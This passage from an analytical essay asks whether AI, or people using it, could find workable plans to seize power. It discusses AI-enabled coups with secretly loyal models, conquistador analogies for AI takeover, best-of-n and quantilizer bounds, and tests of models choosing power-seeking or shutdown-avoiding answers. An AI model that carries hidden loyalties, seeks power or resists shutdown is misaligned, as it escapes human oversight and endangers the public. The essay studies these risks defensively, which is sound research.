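At that pace, the horizon would grow in about five months from 40 hours to 103 hours, the average length of a project in Si and colleagues' experiment. An agent might still be unable to carry out half of those projects, because METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. METR warns that most jobs are messier and involve other people, and that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

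The November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but the recent gains are all well above thirty minutes, where the time a task takes people is a better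 guide to its difficulty for AI.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to apply METR's numbers directly to ordinary work, though METR never claimed to have measured ordinary work. The horizon can be far shorter on messy work and still double every few months.

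A power grab involves both kinds of task. Much of *The Dogs of War* is about purchases and paperwork, and an agent that can do a week of software engineering can probably handle a lot of desk work. It could also have read the gardening society's rules and noticed the six-month wait for a vote. Agents like this can add detail to a vague plan and partly check whether it fits the circumstances, so a text that was too sketchy in 2022 might be detailed enough now. There is much less evidence that they can judge whether a colonel is lying.

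Long plans also depend on reliability. An agent with an even chance of completing each stage of a five-stage plan completes the whole plan about 3 percent of the time. Trying again helps only with some failures. METR found that GPT-5, whose time horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the last group. Retrying is also riskier for a plotter than for a programmer rerunning failed code, because a failed attempt may put the target on guard.

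### Plotters who need no accomplices

Most people who read a coup handbook can't use it because they have no soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle for a few people. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse orders. If machines did those jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

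Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly insist that AI systems in the army or government obey him. Someone who controls an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal to him, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the ones they help to build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to design weapons, break into military computers or plan strategy. The researchers are most worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

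In one scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but the managers decide this would slow the work down. The system will therefore help put a hidden loyalty into the next model if someone tells it to and no law forbids it.

All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper came out in April 2025. The paper assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields and, in the military scenarios, robots that can fully replace soldiers. Models have improved greatly since then, but armies still consist mainly of people. Forethought points out, though, that a plotter wouldn't need a whole army of machines, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening.

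A plotter who needs ten accomplices would have better odds with copies of one AI model than with ten people. If ten people each have an even chance of agreeing and decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about one in a thousand. Ten copies with the same instructions will usually give the same answer, so their chance could be close to one half. The plotter may even avoid that risk by running the model in private, testing its answer beforehand and retraining it if it refuses, without anyone else necessarily finding out. A general can't retrain a colonel who refuses, and the colonel may go to the police. In Singh's account, guesses about which side others will take decide most coups, and machines that simply obey would not need to make such guesses.

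The similarity between copies of a model can also work against the plotter, because if the developer has trained the model well to refuse orders to help with a coup, every copy will refuse. Forethought recommends this kind of training, along with audits for hidden loyalties and a rule that armies buy their AI from several suppliers. A plotter would also have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure of power. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that such a person would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself, because few humans would be left to keep it in check.

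The argument depends very little on what human writing contains. A book wouldn't give the leader of an AI company an obedient workforce, and a student who read the same book would still have no soldiers, human or machine. Much of the existing advice wouldn't apply to the company leader, so old coup plans might be least suited to the people with the greatest means. Luttwak's handbook deals at length with winning over officers, which this leader wouldn't need to do, and no historian has described a coup carried out by machines.

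### What Cortés had with him

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the group behind *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that a weaker AI might be dangerous too. He cited as precedents Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521; Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire about a decade later; and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

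Kokotajlo used Cortés to answer people who thought that an AI could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés landed in a country he knew almost nothing about, with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. His own superiors sent an army to arrest him, but two years after landing he ruled the country.

Better weapons helped Cortés conquer Mexico, but Kokotajlo thought they couldn't be the whole explanation. He imagined Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it, and leaving. He doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He thought the Spaniards also had strategic and diplomatic skill from earlier conquests. An AI with a similar advantage might not need miraculous technology and could work through human allies.

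The usual objection is that the Spanish victory owed much more to local allies and disease than the conquerors' accounts suggest. Cortés needed the king's favour because he had disobeyed his superiors, so he had good reason to stress his own skill and courage in his letters to Spain. Historians now give much more weight to his allies. For his final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local warriors, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had already swept through the region, and historians such as Alfred Crosby have treated such epidemics as central to the conquest.

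Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't explain Albuquerque's victories in Asia, and that in the Americas it helped the Spaniards mainly by weakening and disrupting their opponents. He accepted for a time that his conclusion might hold only in periods of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading several histories. He said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

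The allies fit Kokotajlo's argument fairly well, since winning them was part of the skill he had in mind. Disease is harder to fit, because Cortés neither planned nor understood the epidemic, which killed enemy commanders and left their army much weaker. Three conquerors are also too few to show how often small forces win, particularly since Kokotajlo chose them because they had won.

The objection matters more for anyone who wants to use the conquest as a plan. A reader who believed a version of the story in which a few hundred brave men defeat an empire would bring a few hundred men and expect to win. The Tlaxcalans and the smallpox were major factors, but even a clever reader couldn't fill them in, because nothing in that version shows that they are missing. That version also leaves out how close the plan came to failing. In 1520, Cortés had to fight his way out of the Aztec capital at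 night with heavy losses, and he recovered only because Tlaxcala took him in.

Pizarro seems to have made a borrowed plan work. Like Cortés, he seized the emperor and exploited divisions among his opponents, and Kokotajlo presumed that he had learned from Cortés's experience. But Pizarro had spent more than twenty years in the Americas, and historians generally think he couldn't read. He probably learned whatever he took from Cortés by talking to people who had been there or knew the story.

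A text helps most when the reader already has nearly everything else that the plan requires. Kokotajlo thinks his 500 warriors would have the weapons and training but still lack the experience to use them as Cortés did. The physics library was enough for three people with new physics doctorates to produce a design, but it would have been useless to most other people. Likewise, only a few well-placed people could have used the Nicosia plan or Luttwak's handbook.

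A text that is harmless now could therefore become usable even if its wording never changes. A developer who searched a model's training text in 2022 and found no plan that an AI agent could follow would have to repeat the search as agents improve and whenever someone gives them access to new accounts, money or machines.

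## Choosing the best of many sampled plans

Simple arithmetic sets limits on what a search through a million sampled plans can find, but much also depends on the judge.

### Whether a workable plan turns up

Let *p* be the chance that one sample is a plan of a certain type, such as an executable plan for seizing a particular state. The chance that none of *n* independent samples is such a plan is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

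If *p* is one in ten million, a million samples have about a 10 percent chance of including such a plan. Ten million samples have a 63 percent chance, and thirty million have a 95 percent chance. The one-in-ten-million figure is invented, because nobody has measured *p* for workable seizure plans. If human writing lacks some of the necessary pieces, *p* could be far lower. If *p* were one in 10^20, a billion samples would have only a one in a hundred billion chance of including a workable plan.

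*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people send language models billions of queries a day. An output that appears once in ten million queries would therefore appear hundreds of times a day. But most users aren't asking how to seize power, and nobody collects all the answers and picks out the best plan for a coup.

### How much likelier selection can make a plan

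Best-of-*n* can only return a plan that the model sampled. If the model writes a particular plan with probability *P*, the chance that the plan is among *n* samples is at most *nP*. So choosing the best of *n* samples can make a plan at most *n* times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that the plan is chosen, assuming that no two plans have the same score. Let *F* be the chance that a random sample scores no higher than the plan, and *G* the chance that it scores lower, so that *F* − *G* = *P*. The best of *n* samples scores no higher than the plan with probability *F*^*n*, and lower with probability *G*^*n*, so the plan is chosen with probability *F*^*n* − *G*^*n*. That difference equals (*F* − *G*) multiplied by a sum of *n* terms, none larger than 1,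 so it is at most *nP*, the same limit as before.

Only plans with nearly the highest scores get close to this limit. Choosing the best of ten samples makes a rare plan with the median score about fifty times less likely to appear (10/2^9, or about 0.02). Selection therefore makes a workable plan rarer if the judge scores it as dull.

A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth of plans makes each of them ten times as likely and never picks the others. In general, if it chooses from the top fraction *q*, no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. Suppose plan *x* has probability *P*(*x*) under the base distribution and would do harm *c*(*x*) ≥ 0. The base distribution's expected harm is the sum of *P*(*x*)*c*(*x*) over all plans. The quantilizer's is the sum of *P*(*x*)*c*(*x*)/*q* over only the top plans, so it is at most 1/*q* times as large. By the same reasoning, best-of-n's expected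 harm is at most *n* times the base distribution's.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the bound through its worst case, in which all the hidden problems are in the fraction that the quantilizer keeps. They compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random from a large part of the heap will probably be fine, but someone who picks the most extreme apple may get a bad one. They also ask where a trustworthy distribution would come from, and warn that choosing from a smaller fraction may seem to improve results until it suddenly fails.

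If the base distribution contains one harmful plan in a million, a quantilizer that samples from the top hundredth will pick a harmful plan at most once in ten thousand times. The risk also depends on how much harm a plan would do. If one plan in ten million would kill everyone on Earth, a single random draw from the base distribution carries about 800 expected deaths, and the quantilizer could raise this to 80,000.

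The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains why Taylor still considered the method the best available under her assumptions. If another method makes any plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution, all the hidden harm might be in that plan, so the method has a worse guarantee. Among the methods that stay within this limit, a quantilizer gets the highest score. The argument assumes that the people whose plans make up the base distribution do little hidden harm on average. If a plan could have unlimited hidden effects, good or bad, only plain imitation gives any guarantee.

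Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that tendencies to seek power extend beyond perfect optimisers to many other ways of making decisions. His results cover quantilizers, but with a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely. That distribution is closer to Bensinger's random plans than to the output of a model trained on human writing.

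### What the judge has to recognise

Suppose a million samples contain one executable plan for seizing power and 1,000 vivid plans that wouldn't work. If the judge can't tell these plans apart and prefers them all to everything else, it will pick the executable one about once in 1,001 times. A much better judge might give top marks to the executable plan and to only 1 percent of the unworkable ones, or ten plans. It would then pick the executable plan about once in 11 times.

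The last column of the table applies if the samples have only a 10 percent chance of including the executable plan at all.

| Unworkable plans that get top marks | Real plan wins if it is there | Real plan wins if it has a 10% chance of being there |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| None | 100% | 10% |

Drawing more samples can't make up for a fallible judge, because the number of convincing fakes grows too. If the model writes one real plan per ten million samples and one convincing fake per hundred thousand, a large pool has about a hundred fakes for each real plan. The judge will then pick a real plan about once in 101 times, even if the user draws a billion samples.

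The judge may also prefer plans that only look workable to ones that are. Fiction makes up a larger share of the successful seizures described in text as the amount of power seized grows, and novelists write to convince readers. Even the experts in Si and colleagues' experiment overrated ideas they had only read.

Choosing from a larger pool can even lower the true quality of the selected candidate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines this effect, and Huang, Block and colleagues observed it on school mathematics problems in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025).

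Huang and colleagues also proved that no selection method can fully make up for a poor judge. Their *coverage* number, *C*, is large when the base model rarely produces the answers the user wants. If the user wants one particular plan that appears once in ten million samples, *C* is ten million. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the judge's mean squared error on ordinary samples is *e*, then in the worst case the selected answer falls short of the ideal by at least a quarter of the square root of *Ce*.

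A judge that is completely wrong about one sample in ten million and perfect on all the others has an *e* of one in ten million. *Ce* is then 1, and the selected answer can fall short by a quarter of the whole scale. A judge can therefore be very accurate on average and still be useless for finding a very rare plan, because almost all the plans in that average are ordinary.

Researchers have found ways to stop extra samples from making the result worse. Huang and colleagues proposed an algorithm that limits how far a high score can move the choice away from what the model usually writes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* offers a simple variant of best-of-n that provably removes the problem when the measure of success is how often the chosen answer beats another one. These methods make a flawed judge safer to use, but if the judge scores a real plan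 and a fake one equally, they provide no other way to tell which is real.

Programmers and mathematicians have much better judges than a plotter, who has no checker that can determine whether a colonel will obey. Huang and colleagues list passing a proof checker or a set of program tests among the possible measures of true quality. A proof checker rejects all 1,000 invalid proofs, however elegant they are, so the one valid proof wins whenever it appears, and drawing more samples helps. Program tests are less conclusive because a faulty program can pass them, but they still remove most faulty programs.

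The best available judge of a coup plan might be a general who knows the colonels personally. If he gave top marks to only one unworkable plan in a thousand, a workable plan would have an even chance of being chosen whenever it appeared among the samples. Choosing among sampled plans is therefore most useful to insiders, as is Luttwak's handbook.

### Competing with harmless plans

The seizure plan also has to score at least as well as harmless plans on the user's task. Suppose the gardening society wants to double its income, and someone asks a model for a million plans. One of them is a workable scheme for taking over the committee and selling the land. If it ties for the top score with 10,000 plans for plant sales and grant applications, picking at random among them selects the takeover about one time in 10,000. The takeover is chosen more often only if the judge rates it as likely to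 raise more money and doesn't penalize the method.

This protection weakens as the task gets harder. If Bensinger is right about goals beyond any human's reach, few harmless plans for reaching them will score near the top. Harmless plans offer no protection if the user asks for a seizure of power, although unworkable seizure plans still do.

### Selecting at every step

The limits on best-of-n apply to a user who draws whole plans and then chooses one. A user can instead build a plan one step at a time, drawing ten versions of each step and keeping the best before moving on to the next. At each step, selection can make a continuation up to ten times more likely. These factors multiply, so over 20 steps, a user who draws 200 short samples can make a particular plan up to 10^20 times more likely.

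Beirami and colleagues analyse this method, which they call blockwise best-of-n. They note that it in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete answers, much as a tree search does. They measure how far selection moves the output from the base model with the *KL divergence*, the average natural logarithm of how many times likelier the chosen outputs have become. For one choice among *n* samples, it is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For 20 choices, the limit is 20 times as large, or about 28 when *n* is 10. A user choosing once among whole plans would need more than a trillion samples to move the output that far.

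Suppose a workable plan has 20 steps and the model writes the right step a tenth of the time at each point. The chance that it writes the whole plan in one attempt is 1 in 10^20. If the user samples ten versions of each step, the right one is among them 65 percent of the time, and the chance of getting all 20 right is about 1 in 5,000. With 50 versions of each step, or 1,000 short samples in all, that chance rises to about 90 percent. These figures assume that the judge always recognises the right step.

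The strongest objection to taking comfort from the rarity of workable plans is that each step of a plan might look like something a person would write, while the whole plan resembles no human text. In that case, it wouldn't matter whether the archive contains a complete plan, or that its most ambitious plans are fictional. Taylor's guarantee also weakens over many steps. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer chooses from the top tenth of options at each of 20 steps, the guarantee limits its harm only to 10^20 times the base distribution's, which is no protection.

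The weak point is again the judge, which now has to score unfinished plans. Beirami and colleagues explain that stepwise selection needs a score for partial answers, and cite an argument that this score should predict how good the finished answer will be. A chess program can learn to make this prediction from finished games, but a judge of coup plans would have to decide after step three whether approaching a certain officer will help at step 17. If the judge picks the right step four times in five, the chance of getting all 20 right falls from 90 percent to about 1 percent.

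An agent that acts between steps can judge some of them by their results, such as whether a purchase went through or a message got a friendly reply. But it can't try ten approaches on the same officer and keep the one that worked, because the officer would remember the other nine. Stepwise selection is therefore most dangerous for a plot's desk work and against targets that can't notice or remember failed attempts.

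Another difficulty is that the limits compare the selected plans with what the model writes, which isn't exactly what people write. Suppose no person would write a certain plan, but an imperfect model gives it one chance in a million. Selecting among a million samples could make that plan quite likely. Cohen and colleagues prove something similar for agents that act over a long time. Even a good imitator can't predict with certainty what a person would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to simple courses of action that no person would take. An agent rewarded for results can then choose one of these, and it incurs only a small penalty for straying from the imitator because the imitator gave that action some probability.

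More training data barely helps, because new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model this way and report that its behaviour became bad, though not catastrophic. They suggest an imitator that asks for human help when uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but nobody can yet build one that works exactly as the theory requires.

### Jermyn's argument and the replies

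Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that selecting among a model's samples can't make it more useful without making it more dangerous. He imagines asking a model trained on human text for a good person's plan. A single sample is about as safe as a plan from a random good person. It almost certainly won't take over the world, but it won't solve quantum chemistry either, because both are unlikely under the base distribution.

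Someone who wants better answers can draw many samples and keep the best. The model may then imitate a biologist more capable than any now alive, or a real one doing the best work of their life. It may also imitate a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn thinks the danger comes from both the greater ability of whoever the model imitates and the growing chance that it isn't human. He adds that selection is an inefficient way to gain ability, since each doubling of the number of samples adds only one bit of selection. He expected larger models to be a more efficient way to gain it.

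One reader replied that quantilizers were supposed to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. This reader said they were never supposed to make models of human behaviour safer, and thought the trade-off Jermyn described was fairly unimportant compared with the risk that the base distribution is unsafe to begin with. Another reader pointed out that the guarantee fails if the hidden harm from an action has no upper limit. Jermyn agreed, and doubted that anyone could find a useful limit.

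A third reader suggested asking the model only for the work of a fairly good biologist and feeding its output back into its training, so that the standard of "fairly good" work rises over time. Jermyn thought this might be better than asking for superhuman work directly, because the model might never switch suddenly from imitating people to imitating an AI. He still worried that a gradual path could end at a very dangerous model. Repeated retraining is also a form of stepwise selection, so small shifts can compound over many rounds.

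Jermyn is right that stronger selection raises the limit on danger, but the danger itself need not rise. If harmful plans score no better than others, a quantilizer picks them as often as they appear in the base distribution, and if they score worse, it picks them less often. Stronger selection increases the danger only when the judge tends to score harmful plans higher. This is quite likely for a task such as winning a war, and much less likely for planning a plant sale with a judge who dislikes fraud.

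### Measuring how rare an output is

All these calculations need a value for *p*, and ordinary testing can't supply one when *p* is very small. A tester who draws 10,000 samples and finds no plans for seizing power can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that *p* is below about 3 in 10,000. A search through a million samples could still turn up about 300 such plans.

Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the rate of rare outputs that takes less computation. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw samples from the altered version, and correct for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing answer *x* and *r*(*x*) is the altered version's, each harmful answer counts as *p*(*x*)/*r*(*x*) instead of 1. For example, if 100 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful and the original is 10,000 times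 less likely to write each of them, the estimated rate for the original is 100/500 × 1/10,000, or one in 50,000.

The researchers tried this on 313 harmful requests, using five fairly small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The new method generally matched this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from only 500 samples.

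Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobia. The most effective of 25 rewordings, all with much the same meaning, raised this to 28 percent. Rewording a request can apparently achieve more than drawing a million samples. But a model can easily write xenophobic text and has learned to refuse, so a new wording only has to get past the refusal. Nobody knows how to write a workable plan for taking over the world, and a new wording can't supply that knowledge.

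In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the highest probability that any one of many untested requests will produce an unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for each request in a test set, then extrapolate from the ten highest. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides the logarithm of the highest probability by about the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is 10^−8 among 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000, the logarithm has halved, so the highest should be about 10^−2 among 10,000 requests and about 10^−1 among 100,000.

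The researchers used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. To test power-seeking, they wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as telling it to be a medical assistant with a certain personality, and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power or help it avoid shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

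Researchers could use both methods to measure how often a model proposes a power grab when someone asks for help with an ordinary task, and how much that depends on the wording of the request. Both methods have limits even for this purpose. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal workings, and they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length first. Their estimates near one in ten million are hard to check because 10,000 ordinary samples would almost never contain such an output. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but a determined plotter's requests might not.

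It would be much harder to measure how often the proposed plans would *work*. Both methods need a judge to decide which outputs count, and if the judge mistakes vivid plans for workable ones, the estimate will be wrong, however precise it is. The altered model would also have to write workable plans more often than the original, and making it more willing to do harm wouldn't necessarily make it a better planner. If none of its samples contained a workable plan, the estimate would be zero even if the true probability were higher.

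A simulated gardening society would be a good place to start. Researchers could write its rule book, decide how the treasurer and members respond, and have a program check whether each plan wins control of the committee. They could then estimate how often a model writes plans that work and how often it writes ones that only persuade a reader. The ratio between the two would replace the invented figures in the judge example, but it would hold only for a society whose members behave as programmed.
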